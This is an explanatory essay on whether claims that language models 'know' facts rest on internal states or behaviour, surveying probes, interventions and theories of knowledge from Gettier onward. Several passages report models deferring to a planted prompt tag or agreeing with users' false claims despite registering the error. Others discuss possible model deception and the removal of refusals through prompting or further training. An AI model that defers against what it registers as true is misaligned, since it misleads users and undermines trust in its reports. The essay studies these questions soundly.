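# Do knowledge attributions to language models rest on internal states or on behaviour?

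## What does it mean to say that a language model knows something?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people routinely say that the models know things. For example, a chatbot asked for the capital of Australia will almost certainly reply "Canberra", and most users would then say that the model knows that Canberra is the capital. A claim that a person, animal or system knows something is called a knowledge attribution.

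People often say that a language model knows something because it answers correctly, as Broersen (2025) notes in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*. Others say so because something inside the model seems to store the fact. It is less clear what they mean in either case. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) looked at technical research that credits models with knowing facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and found no clear definition of this kind of knowledge, nor any conditions a model must meet to have it.

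### From question to answer

Whatever the model has learned about Australia is stored in its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next word in a huge collection of text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. The text includes sentences about Canberra, but nobody separately enters the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital, and the trained network contains no table of countries and capitals.

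After training the weights stay fixed. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, go through what happens when a user then types a question. For the Australian question the steps are these:

1. The software puts the developer's standing instructions in front of the question and cuts the whole text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, typically several hundred or more.
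3. These lists pass through the layers of the network. At every layer, and at every token position, the network computes a new list. Each such list is a hidden state.
4. From the last hidden state at the last position, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next.
5. The software picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often a less probable token gets through.
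6. The chosen token joins the text and the process repeats from step 3, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

Researchers look for knowledge in step 3. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as adding two updates to the running hidden state. The attention update brings in information from other positions, so the position at the end of the question can draw on both "capital" and "Australia". The other update transforms each position separately, and interpretability researchers have traced much factual retrieval to it.

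For step 4, the *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) use the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". A model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still. In the Australian case "Sydney" is the obvious runner-up. If an answer takes several tokens, its probability is a product, with each token conditional on everything before it:

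P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Because of step 5, the same model can give different answers to the same question on different occasions, with no change in its weights. Prompts don't change the weights either. If a user pastes in an article about Canberra, the hidden states can carry its contents for as long as the conversation lasts, but as Jurafsky and Martin point out, whatever the model picked up that way is gone when the conversation ends. (So "the model knows" can be ambiguous between the trained network and the network plus whatever text it has in front of it. The Australian question, asked with nothing else in the prompt, concerns the trained network.)

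A model that has only been pretrained is also poor at conversation. When researchers told an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another instruction of the same sort. Developers therefore train the network further by showing it many instructions with suitable responses, then pushing it towards replies that human or machine judges prefer, and then rewarding it for correct answers in areas such as mathematics where a program can check them. The judges sometimes prefer false replies. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example adapted from a preference dataset in which the favoured reply to a question about ketchup includes the claim that Americans call all processed, bottled foods "smoothies". A chatbot's answer about Canberra therefore depends both on the facts that pretraining left in the weights and on what later training rewarded.

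### Probes and interventions

A hidden state is a long list of unlabelled numbers, so one can't find "Canberra" in it just by looking. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from hidden states. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces facts from training data through to a model's outputs, gives a typical method for training a probe to detect whether an answer is correct. Researchers pair each of many questions once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one, such as "Canberra" and "Sydney" for the question about Australia. They run both versions through the model and record the hidden state at the last token, at each layer. For each layer, they then train a logistic regression, a simple formula that weights the numbers, adds them up and returns a probability that the answer is correct. They keep the layer whose classifier best separates right from wrong answers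 on questions outside its training set. A probe that does well on new questions shows that the hidden states differ systematically between right and wrong answers. However, the model may not use that difference. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can succeed on hidden states with no causal connection to the output.

To test whether an internal state affects a model's output, researchers can intervene by changing that state and observing what happens to the output. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. The model answered "Austin", and they found internal features for Dallas being in Texas, followed by features for Austin being the capital of Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed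 to "Sacramento". If the model had merely memorised the answer to this question, the replacement would not be expected to produce the capital of California. Anthropic acknowledges that even on short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes.

### Three claims in one sentence

The sentence "the model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia" attributes propositional knowledge, knowing that something is the case, rather than knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle. Philosophers write *p* for whatever the "that" clause states. When people say that a model knows *p*, they may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

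The weakest reading of "the model knows that *p*" is that information about *p* can be recovered from the model. This means that some readout gives the right answer. A readout is any procedure for getting an answer from a model, whether from the text it generates, the probabilities it assigns to words, or a probe of its internal states. An atlas meets this condition for facts about Canberra, since a reader can look them up, but no one says the atlas knows them.

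A stronger claim is that the system is in a belief-like state that *p*, meaning that it takes *p* to be true in some sense that affects what it does. Whether language models have such states is disputed. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) surveys a range of positions. At one end is the view that the whole idea is a category error. At the other is a view it credits to Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, that our everyday practice of saying that chatbots answer questions already justifies crediting them with the beliefs that answering presupposes. Belief-like states can be false. A person can wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a model might too.

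The strongest claim is that the system knows *p*. Knowledge is factive, which means that one can know *p* only if *p* is true. Nobody knows that Sydney is the capital of Australia, however firmly they believe it. Most philosophers think that knowledge requires more than true belief, since a belief can be true by luck, as in Gettier cases.

A successful probe for correct answers directly supports the claim that those answers can be recovered from the model's internal states. Showing that the model knows them takes further argument, and what that argument must show depends on what one thinks knowledge attributions rest on.

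### Internal states or behaviour

If knowledge attributions rest on internal states, a model knows about Canberra only if something inside it has the right content and plays the right role in its processing. Such a state is usually called a representation. Machine-learning researchers often use the word for any internal pattern that correlates with some feature of the input, but philosophers require more. According to Millière and Buckner, theories of representation have largely converged on two conditions: the state must reliably carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information in its later processing and behaviour. They add that a genuine representation can be wrong. If a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees, a theory of representation has to explain why the state means "fly" and not "fly or bee", so that responding to a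 bee is a mistake. The first two conditions correspond fairly closely to the two experimental tools, since a probe can show that the information is present and an intervention can show that the model uses it. Neither tool establishes what the state is supposed to represent, which we need to know to say when it is wrong.

The other possible basis for attributing knowledge is behaviour, or more exactly dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to respond in certain ways under certain conditions; a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. A single answer of "Canberra" is weak evidence of a disposition. A model disposed to treat Canberra as Australia's capital would also give the answer in French, say which city a visitor to the federal parliament should fly to, and correct a user who wrote that the capital was Sydney. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic)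 Needs Behavior*, defend a version of the view that behaviour has priority over internal states. They argue that methods which map internal features onto beliefs and desires are too fragile to give the results researchers need. Goldstein and Levinstein consider both in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examining whether models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act.

For most models and most simple questions, internal states and behaviour probably support the same attribution, so it makes little practical difference which one a speaker relies on. The choice matters when they disagree, since a model can have the relevant internal state without the matching behaviour, or the reverse.

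A model can give the right answer without a suitable internal state. A badly trained model might give "Canberra" and "Sydney" equal probability and produce "Canberra" only by chance. Another might have memorised the answer to one exact wording of the question and fail if the question were rephrased. Similarly, Budding recounts the case of a vision model that correctly labelled pictures of horses because every horse picture in its training set carried a watermark.

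A real model's correct answer about Canberra can also look suspect. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) reports the output of a small model that correctly named Canberra as the capital, but then called it the country's largest city and placed it on the northern coast, with over 3 million people. Canberra is inland, in the south-east, and has roughly half a million. These errors don't prove that the model lacked a suitable internal state, because plenty of people know the name of a capital but not where it is. But they raise the question of how much more the model had than a habit of producing one word after certain others.

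State and behaviour can also disagree in the opposite way, when a model has a suitable internal state but gives a wrong answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) gives an example from DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model was given the question about Australia's capital in multiple-choice form, with a tag in the prompt stating that the system had confirmed answer A, Sydney. It wrote that the actual capital was Canberra and that Australia had built the city as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne, but then deferred to the tag and chose Sydney. Anyone who looked only at the final choice would conclude that the model didn't know the capital. But the written reasoning is also behaviour, so someone who bases knowledge attributions on behaviour can reply that the final choice was too little behaviour to judge from.

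That reply is harder to make when the evidence comes from inside the network. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) concludes that models that agree with a user's false claim, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, do so despite registering the error, not because they fail to register it. Across twelve openly available models, the same small group of attention heads (components of the attention update) carried a signal that a statement was false, both when the model judged the statement in isolation and when a user pressed for agreement. In Gemma-2-2B, one of the smaller models, switching these heads off raised the rate of agreement with users' errors from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging facts barely changed (69% to 70%).

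This is good evidence that the signal exists and that it affects whether the model defers. Whether the signal amounts to knowledge is a separate question, which the paper doesn't clearly answer. Its title says that the models "know", but the text says that its talk of lying implies nothing about "phenomenal knowing or intent".

### What depends on the choice

People most often attribute knowledge to a language model when deciding whether to trust its answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores best by guessing whenever it is unsure. Training models to do well on such tests also rewards guessing, and some of their correct answers will be guesses. A user who wants to rely on a model's next answer therefore needs to know whether its last one was more than a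 guess. Someone who grounds knowledge in behaviour will check by asking more varied questions, while someone who grounds it in internal states will want to examine those states.

Developers and governments also want to find out whether a model knows dangerous things, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible. A model that refuses to discuss the subject gives few useful answers whether or not it knows. If knowing takes only a suitable internal state, the model may know even while it refuses. If knowing is a disposition, whether it knows depends on which conditions count, particularly whether they include a cleverly worded prompt or a little further training that removes the refusals. Barez and colleagues stress that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify its absence, which a safety case would need to establish.

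The choice between internal states and behaviour most directly affects judgements of honesty. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that whether a language model's false statement is deceptive depends on what the model believes. If a model says Australia's capital is Sydney because nothing in it favours Canberra, it has made a mistake. If it has a working representation of Canberra as the capital and still answers "Sydney", it may be deceiving the user, but it may also be playing a role, or the prompt may have changed what it believes. The paper notes that these possibilities are hard to tell apart in practice.

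## Can knowledge be defined as true belief plus something more?

A reductive analysis of knowledge defines it by simpler conditions. Most attempts start from true belief and look for what to add, and the usual candidate is justification, which means roughly having good grounds. With S for the subject, who might be any person, the result is the justified-true-belief analysis:

S knows that *p* if and only if *p* is true, S believes that *p*, and S is justified in believing that *p*.

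Because the definition says "if and only if", one possible case is enough to refute it, either where the conditions hold and S doesn't know, or where S knows and a condition fails. Philosophers therefore test it on invented stories. The analysis is often called "traditional", although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), it was mostly its twentieth-century critics who spelled it out.

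Definitions of knowledge include a truth condition because knowledge is factive, meaning that people can know only what is true. Most philosophers treat apparent counterexamples as exaggeration, such as when people say "everyone knew the home team would lose" after the team has come back to win.

The belief condition requires S to have more or less settled the question of whether *p*, not merely to think *p* probable. Colin Radford objected to the condition in 1966 with the case of Albert, who takes a quiz on English history and doesn't think he knows the answers. Albert thinks he is guessing when he gives 1603 as the year Queen Elizabeth died, but that answer is correct, as are most of his others. Radford concluded that Albert had learned the date and still knew it without believing it. Many ordinary speakers apparently agree. Defenders of the condition reply either that Albert has a tacit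 belief or that he is too unsure to know.

Justification is meant to exclude lucky guesses. If William becomes convinced, for no reason, that a coin will land tails, and it does, his belief is true but he didn't know. Someone can be justified in a belief without having argued for it, or being able to. Most people would struggle to argue that five plus five is ten, but they still know it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified. Internalists think it depends only on the believer's own mental states, such as the evidence they have. Externalists think other things can matter, such as whether the process that produced the belief usually produces true ones. If externalists are right, even a complete inspection of the believer might not reveal whether a belief is justified.

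### The Ford and the stopped clock

Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, argued against defining knowledge as justified true belief. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that a person who is justified in believing one thing and correctly deduces another from it is justified in believing the second too.

Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. For as long as Smith can remember, Jones has owned a car and it has always been a Ford, and Jones has just offered Smith a lift while driving one. Smith also has a friend called Brown, but has no idea where Brown is. Smith picks a city at random and comes to believe that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Smith sees that this follows from Jones's owning a Ford, because an "either/or" statement is true if one half of it is. But Jones doesn't own a Ford now, and the one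 he is driving is rented. By coincidence, Brown is in Barcelona. Smith's belief is therefore true and justified, yet it seems clear that it isn't knowledge.

Bertrand Russell had already described a simpler example. Someone looks at a clock that has stopped, and happens to look at the moment when the time it shows is right. They have a true belief about the time, and good reason for it, since clocks usually work. They still don't know what time it is. (The Indian philosopher Dharmottara had a similar case in about 770: a thirsty traveller sees a mirage, goes to the spot, and finds water there under a rock.)

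### How the belief came about

Smith reasoned from something false. In 1963, Michael Clark proposed that a belief counts as knowledge only if all the grounds for it are true, and the grounds for those grounds as well. This no-false-premises condition handles the Ford case, and the clock case too if "this clock is working" counts as one of the person's grounds. But it is too weak in some cases and too strong in others. Suppose James sees a perfect robot dog in a field and takes it for a real one, while a real dog lies out of sight a few feet away. His belief that there is a dog in the field is true, and arguably he didn't infer it from anything, so the condition doesn't rule it out as knowledge. To show that the condition is also too strong, Keith Lehrer imagined a Smith who believes that someone in his office owns a Ford because he thinks that two colleagues, Jones and Brown, each own one.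 He is right about Jones but wrong about Brown, so one of his grounds is false, yet he surely knows that someone in the office owns a Ford.

In *A Causal Theory of Knowing* (1967), Alvin Goldman argued that Smith lacked knowledge because Brown's being in Barcelona had nothing to do with why Smith believed what he did. Goldman proposed that S knows an empirical fact *p* if and only if the fact that *p* is causally connected, in an appropriate way, with S's believing it. Perception and memory are appropriate connections, and so is a causal chain that S correctly reconstructs by well-supported inference. For example, someone who finds old lava around a mountain and infers that the mountain once erupted knows this if the lava came from the eruption. They would not know it if someone had cleared that lava away and a stranger had later scattered other lava to make the place look volcanic, even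 though their evidence and their true belief would be the same.

The fact need not cause the belief, since both can have a common cause. If a friend tells S on Sunday that she intends to go into town on Monday, her intention causes both her trip and S's belief about it, so S can know about the trip in advance. S also doesn't have to remember the evidence. Goldman knew that Lincoln was born in 1809 long after forgetting where he had read it, presumably in an encyclopedia. His theory still counts this as knowledge because memory preserved the causal connection between the fact and his belief.

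Goldman gave up the causal requirement nine years later. In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976), he describes Henry, who is driving through the countryside and pointing out a barn to his son. The barn is real and in plain view. But Henry has just entered a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road, and he would have mistaken any of them for a barn. Most philosophers think Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn, even though the barn caused his belief through normal eyesight.

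Goldman then proposed that knowledge requires a reliable process. In its simplest form, reliabilism replaces justification with the condition that the belief came from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. That excludes William's coin and makes it easy to credit animals with knowledge. However, it doesn't obviously exclude Henry, whose eyesight is rarely wrong about barns. Goldman therefore also required that S be able to tell the actual situation apart from any relevant alternative in which *p* is false. Because there are fake barns all around Henry, it is a relevant alternative that this one is fake, and he couldn't tell if it were. The difficulty is deciding which alternatives are relevant. Goldman asked whether the alternative would still be relevant if the only fakes were in Sweden, or if a single fake had once stood there, and he left the question open.

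### How the belief would vary

Robert Nozick made the comparison with other possible situations explicit in 1981. His condition is now called sensitivity:

if *p* were false, S would not believe that *p* (by the method S actually used).

To apply this test, we suppose that *p* is false, keep everything else as close to the actual situation as possible, and ask what S would then believe. The person looking at the stopped clock fails it, because if they had looked a few minutes later, they would still have read the same time.

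Requiring sensitivity excludes too much. In an example from Sosa's *Dreams and Skeptics* (2005), a man drops a rubbish bag down the chute of his apartment building. As he takes the lift down, he seems to know that the bag is in the basement. But his belief is insensitive, because if the bag weren't there, it would have snagged in the chute, which almost never happens, and he would still believe that it was in the basement. Requiring sensitivity also implies that someone can know one thing without knowing another that obviously follows from it. George can know that he has hands, because he would have noticed if he had lost them. But he can't know that no demon is tricking a handless George into thinking that he has hands, because he wouldn't notice if one were. Saul Kripke found a similar oddity in Henry's case. If the fake barns are all green and the real ones are all red, Henry's belief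 that he sees a red barn is sensitive, but his belief that he sees a barn may not be.

Most philosophers who still want a condition of this kind prefer safety, which looks like sensitivity turned round. Sosa's formulation from 1999 is

if S were to believe that *p*, *p* would be true.

Timothy Williamson's version is that someone who knows "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case" (from his 2000 book, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*). Both philosophers mean that S doesn't believe *p* falsely in any possible situation close to the actual one. The man in the lift meets this condition because bags rarely snag, but the clock-watcher doesn't, because they could easily have looked a little earlier or later.

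Safety is different from high probability. A ticket in a million-ticket lottery will almost certainly lose, but someone who believes it will lose only because of the odds doesn't know this. On the usual view, the belief isn't safe either, because any ticket could easily have been drawn. Williamson (2009) argues in *Probability and Danger* that safety concerns which possibilities are close, and that in extreme cases people can know things that were objectively improbable.

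There are counterexamples to safety both as a necessary condition for knowledge and as a sufficient one. In one, adapted from Juan Comesaña, Andy is planning a party at his house and doesn't want John to come. He has told Judy to let him know if she invites John, so that he can move the party. John introduces himself to Judy as Jack, she tells him where the party is, and Andy doesn't move it. John seems to know the location, but he would have been wrong if he had given his real name, so some knowledge may be unsafe.

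A belief can also be safe without being knowledge. Suppose a thermometer is broken, but a hidden agent keeps adjusting the room's temperature to match the reading. Anyone who consults the thermometer will be right and couldn't easily be wrong, but they are reading a broken instrument. In a related puzzle from Sosa, someone accepts every statement of the form *x* + *y* = *z* with two-digit numbers just because it has that form, including 22 + 22 = 44. That sum could not have been false, so the belief is trivially safe, but the person plainly doesn't know it. Williamson and Duncan Pritchard both respond by widening the safety test so that the believer must also avoid error about similar propositions. The belief fails this test because the same habit leads to accepting 22 + 22 = 45.

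It is hard to say how similar a case must be to count when judging whether a belief is safe. *Etiological Proper Function and the Safety Condition* describes safety as a template with blanks for the relevant situations, methods, environments and propositions, and tries to fill them in by appeal to what a way of forming beliefs evolved or developed to do. Williamson doesn't think the blanks can be filled without mentioning knowledge. On his view, we may have to judge whether S knows before we can judge whether S's belief was safe. If he is right, safety can be necessary for knowledge without helping to define it.

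### Skill and causal structure

Sosa later moved from safety to an account based on skill, or intellectual virtue. He compares a believer to an archer, whose shot can be skilful and hit the target without hitting it because of the skill. For example, one gust of wind might blow a well-shot arrow off course and a second might blow it back. Similarly, a belief can be skilfully formed and true without being true because of the skill. Sosa calls a belief apt when its truth manifests the believer's skill, and identifies knowledge with apt belief. The Ford case closely parallels the archer's, since Smith reasoned well but the car was rented, and his belief was true only because of where Brown happened to be.

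Henry's case is harder for virtue theorists, since he seems to see the real barn by ordinary skill. Some reply that he lacks the skill while surrounded by fakes. Sosa accepts that Henry knows but says he lacks a further, reflective kind of knowledge. Accepting that Henry knows is a smaller concession than it may seem, since Vandenburgh's *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge* cites experiments in which many people said that the person in a fake-barn case did know.

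Vandenburgh's own proposal combines the causal theory with safety. Its basic idea is to replace closeness between possible situations with a list of the ways in which a causal process can go wrong. Suppose that someone sees what looks like a sheep in a field. With "or", "and" and "not" in their logical senses, the causal structure is

looks like a sheep = (sheep and not hidden) or lookalike.

The two possible errors here are "hidden", which stands for anything that keeps a sheep from looking like one, and "lookalike", which stands for anything other than a sheep that produces the appearance of one, such as a woolly-looking rock. A belief that *p*, based on some evidence, is causally safe if *p* is true in every causally relevant alternative in which the person has that evidence. An alternative is causally relevant if each error in it is either reasonably probable, given the evidence, or present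 in the actual case.

When someone sees a sheep in ordinary conditions, no error occurs and none is probable. Alternatives with a lookalike are therefore irrelevant, every remaining alternative contains a sheep, and the belief is causally safe. Now suppose that the person is looking at a rock that resembles a sheep, while a real sheep stands out of view. Because the lookalike is present in the actual case, the alternative with a rock and no sheep is relevant, and the belief is not causally safe. This holds whether or not the sheep could easily have wandered off. Ordinary safety does depend on that, because if the sheep had nowhere else to go, the belief could not easily have been false and would count as safe.

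The same reasoning applies to the party. People seldom move parties, and Andy didn't move this one, so John's belief is causally safe however close he came to giving his real name. The reasoning also distinguishes the lottery from a newspaper report of the result. Even if the paper misprints the winning number as often as a given ticket wins, a reader can learn the result from the paper, because the draw causes what the paper prints. The odds on a ticket have no causal connection to which number wins.

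Vandenburgh points out where the proposal becomes unclear. Whether Henry knows depends on whether one counts fake barns locally, where they are common, or everywhere, where they are rare. Vandenburgh prefers to count locally. In a harder case, a hidden agent measures the temperature by some other means and then sets a thermometer's reading. If the agent counts as part of the normal causal structure, a person who takes the thermometer for an ordinary one can have a causally safe belief by luck. One can avoid this result by changing the causal model, but then whether the belief counts as safe depends largely on which model one chooses.

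### Zagzebski's recipe

By the early 1990s, the pattern of repair and counterexample had gone on for thirty years. Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, argued that it would never end, so long as philosophers kept analysing knowledge as true belief plus some further condition that makes truth likely but doesn't guarantee it. Call the condition X. A counterexample then takes two steps:

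1. Describe a belief that meets X as fully as knowledge requires, but is false through bad luck.
2. Add a piece of good luck that makes the belief true after all, without affecting X.

Zagzebski was arguing against Alvin Plantinga, who had proposed that S knows something only if S's faculties are working properly in a suitable environment. In her example, Mary has good eyesight and often recognises her husband in his usual chair across a dim living room. One evening the man in the chair is his brother, who looks like him and whom Mary has good reason to think is in Australia. Nothing is wrong with her eyes or the room, but she makes the kind of mistake that people with good faculties occasionally make, and falsely believes that her husband is in the living room. If her husband is also in the room, on the far side where she can't see him, her belief is true and her faculties are working exactly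 as well as before, but she still doesn't know that he is there.

The recipe also works when the belief doesn't rest on a false premise. Dr Jones diagnoses virus X from a patient's symptoms, which match no other known virus, and a very high antibody count. All her evidence is true. But an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies are left over from an old infection (step 1). The patient also caught virus X a day or two ago, too recently for it to have had any effect (step 2). Dr Jones's diagnosis is therefore correct, but the infection that makes it correct did not cause any of her evidence.

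One way to block the recipe is to choose an X that no false belief can meet, which makes step 1 impossible. A few philosophers think justification itself is such an X, so that nobody is ever justified in believing a falsehood. This view has unwelcome consequences. It implies that Mary is justified in believing that her husband is in the room on an ordinary evening but not on the evening of the brother's visit, though she has been just as careful and the scene looks the same to her. It also makes the truth condition redundant.

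Closing the gap protects an analysis only from this recipe. Goldman's causal theory had no gap, because a belief can't be causally connected to something that isn't the case, but the fake-barn case refuted it anyway. Safety has no gap either, because the close situations in which the belief must be true include the actual one, yet the case of the thermometer in the adjusted room still counts against it. Causal safety also guarantees truth, as Vandenburgh notes, but its defenders still have to answer the case of the agent who sets the display.

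Zagzebski's argument also doesn't show that knowledge has no definition. Step 2 assumes that one can make the belief true without changing whether it meets X. That holds for evidence, reliability and properly working faculties, none of which depend on who is sitting unseen across the room. It fails for conditions about how a belief is related to its truth, such as the condition that the belief is not true by luck. A false belief meets that condition because it isn't true at all, but it no longer does once step 2 makes it true by luck. Zagzebski allows for this, and suggests that an analysis will always have to mention luck. But the analysis must then specify which kind of luck prevents knowledge. Someone who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and reads it is lucky to have learned what is in it, but they still know it. If we can only identify the harmful luck as the kind that prevents knowledge,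 the definition is circular.

### Doing without the extra condition, or without a definition

Crispin Sartwell drew the opposite lesson in two papers of the early 1990s, arguing that knowledge is merely true belief. On his view, knowledge is the goal of inquiry, and justification is a means of reaching that goal, not part of it. Some ordinary talk fits this view. As John Hawthorne has observed, if a teacher asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the answer seems to be the number who say "Vienna", whatever their reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this lightweight knowledge and reports that most philosophers who accept it think there is a stronger kind too. The coin case is a good reason to agree with them. William was convinced, so Sartwell can't set the case aside by saying that most lucky guessers don't really believe their guesses. And a person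 choosing whom to ask next time wants to tell William apart from someone who had looked.

Another reply is that a rough analysis is good enough. Few interesting concepts have exact definitions, and people use them without trouble. Edward Craig argued in 1990 that the concept of knowledge serves to pick out reliable informants, and he defended an account built for that purpose even though it gives counterintuitive results in some cases. A rough analysis seems reasonable where the cases it gets wrong are rare. People don't often look at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time, so "justified true belief" will seldom mislead anyone about what their neighbours know. How far the same holds for language models depends on how often their correct answers are correct by luck.

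Williamson concludes that knowledge should be taken as basic. He regards it as a mental state in its own right, not a compound of belief and other things, and he sees no more reason to expect a definition by necessary and sufficient conditions for "knowledge" than for "animal". The long run of failed analyses is some evidence for this view, but the positive case depends mostly on how much one can explain by starting from knowledge. Williamson still accepts that knowing entails truth and belief, and that it requires safety. These conditions can therefore serve as tests that a knowledge attribution might fail, whether or not any list of them adds up to a definition.

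### Why one observation isn't enough

A working clock and one that stopped at 8:22 last week show the same time in photographs taken at 8:22. To tell them apart, one has to open them up or come back later. Similarly, Henry says "barn" in a district of fake barns exactly as he would anywhere else, and his brain could be in exactly the same state. If the fakes deprive him of knowledge, we could not tell from his answer or from a complete record of his brain at that moment.

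A language model's answer of "Canberra" is like one of these photographs, and so is a probe's reading of one hidden state. Nearly all the repairs to the justified-true-belief analysis concern either how a belief came about or how it would vary in other circumstances. Evidence about how it came about has to come from the training and computation that led to the answer, and evidence about how it would vary has to come from comparing what the model does across different situations. Goldman warned in 1967 that an account of what makes it true that someone knows something is not a procedure for finding out whether they do, and that finding out may sometimes be impossible.

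## Is knowledge a natural kind with causal effects of its own?

One can try to study knowledge, rather than define it, the way chemists study water. They learned that water is H2O by examining samples, not by asking which liquids in invented stories people would call "water". Studying knowledge this way assumes that it is a natural kind, a grouping found in nature whose members share properties for a common causal reason.

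Philosophers of science most often use Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds, on which a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Stripes, retractable claws and a gut suited to meat occur together in tigers because tigers share ancestors, interbreed and develop in similar ways. A zoologist who finds an unusual enzyme in ten tigers can therefore expect it in an eleventh. White things don't form a natural kind, since someone who learns that snow melts has learned nothing about chalk. In *NK≠HPC*, Magnus quotes an early version of the account by Hilary Kornblith, in which the properties themselves "work to maintain and reinforce each other" when the environment changes. Magnus argues that this popular version differs from Boyd's own.

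A tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger, so a kind can have exceptions that would refute a definition. The account also leaves some freedom in where to draw a kind's boundaries. Craver, in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that convention always plays some part in deciding which mechanisms define kinds. People might reasonably disagree about whether training a network resembles an animal's evolution and learning closely enough for the knowledge each produces to be the same kind.

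### Knowledge in animals

Kornblith made the best-known case that knowledge is a natural kind in his 2002 book *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature*. His evidence comes from cognitive ethology, the study of animals' minds through their behaviour. Stephens (2016), in *A Pluralist Account of Knowledge as a Natural Kind*, reconstructs the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. To meet its biological needs, an animal has to recognise certain features of its environment, so it must be able to represent them.
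2. Ethologists can't explain much of what animals do without crediting them with beliefs and desires. Without these, a description of behaviour is only a list of bodily motions.
3. Animals that regularly succeed in an environment must have a stable capacity for forming true beliefs about it.
4. Successful behaviour helps animals to survive and reproduce, so natural selection preserves such capacities.

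Kornblith concludes that when ethologists write that animals know things, they are referring to a real phenomenon, namely reliably produced true belief. Suppose a jay hides acorns in autumn and digs one up in January. A true belief about where the acorn is would explain that one success, even if the jay had formed the belief by luck. But a reliable memory for hiding places can explain how jays as a species survive winter after winter on hidden food, which luck can't.

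Reliabilists also use "reliably produced true belief" to define the concept of knowledge, but Kornblith holds that epistemology studies "knowledge itself, not our concept of knowledge". Judgements about stopped clocks help to pick out the subject at the start of an inquiry, but they lose their authority as theories improve, much as the impression that whales are fish did in zoology. On this approach, if reliably produced true belief turns out to explain how animals cope with the world, one odd case in which people hesitate to call it knowledge does not refute the account.

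Kornblith also argues that human knowledge is the same kind of thing as animal knowledge. Many philosophers think that human knowers can reflect on their reasons, but he replies that introspection is too unreliable to mark an important boundary. If he is right, a language model doesn't need to be able to inspect its own reasons to know something. But a model has no biological needs, so his argument applies to models only if training can do for them what natural selection has done for jays.

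Natural selection doesn't always favour truth, either. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle will usually be wrong about there being a fox, but it may well outlive a rabbit that waits to be sure. The jay's memory, by contrast, is useful only if it is accurate. We therefore have to ask of each capacity whether its accuracy made it useful.

Stephens accepts that knowledge is a natural kind but doesn't think one science should decide what it is. Martin Kusch had already asked why ethology should take precedence over the sociology of scientific knowledge, which studies knowledge as a social phenomenon. Stephens adds the example of cognitive neuroscience, where researchers use "knowledge" for what long-term memory stores. One textbook Stephens quotes illustrates semantic memory, or memory for general facts, with knowing that Paris is the capital of France. But another description of semantic memory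 includes "opinions and beliefs", and people often misremember, so knowledge in the neuroscientists' sense requires neither truth nor reliability. Stephens proposes that ethologists and neuroscientists are studying the same phenomenon, with ethologists asking why animals have it and neuroscientists asking how it works. Long-term memory may be the structure underlying what ethologists call knowledge.

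I don't think the quotations support quite that much.

Neuroscientists apply the word "knowledge" to stored information, but this usage doesn't make stored information the same phenomenon as reliably true belief. Machine-learning researchers use the word in much the same way when they write about the knowledge stored in a model's weights. A model could store the false information that Sydney is Australia's capital in the same way it stores a truth. To predict when the model will be right, we have to distinguish stored information from reliably true belief, which Kornblith's notion of knowledge does, unlike the neuroscientists'.

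### The burglar and the diamond

Kornblith's argument concerns how whole species succeed, while Williamson argues that knowledge also explains what individuals do. He treats knowing as a factive attitude, like perceiving, remembering or regretting that something is so. Someone can remember that it rained only if it did rain, and anyone who remembers it also knows it. Williamson therefore describes knowing as the most general factive mental state, the one a person is in whenever they are in any of the others. True belief isn't such a state, because it combines a mental state, belief, with something that isn't mental, truth. Logins, in *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors*, compares this description of knowledge to describing football as a game in which players kick a ball towards a goal. Both descriptions help people recognise the thing described without giving necessary and sufficient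 conditions for it.

Many philosophers think a genuine mental state must explain some actions that no other state could explain as well. Knowledge seems to fail this test, because someone who wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge will go to the fridge whether or not they know it is there.

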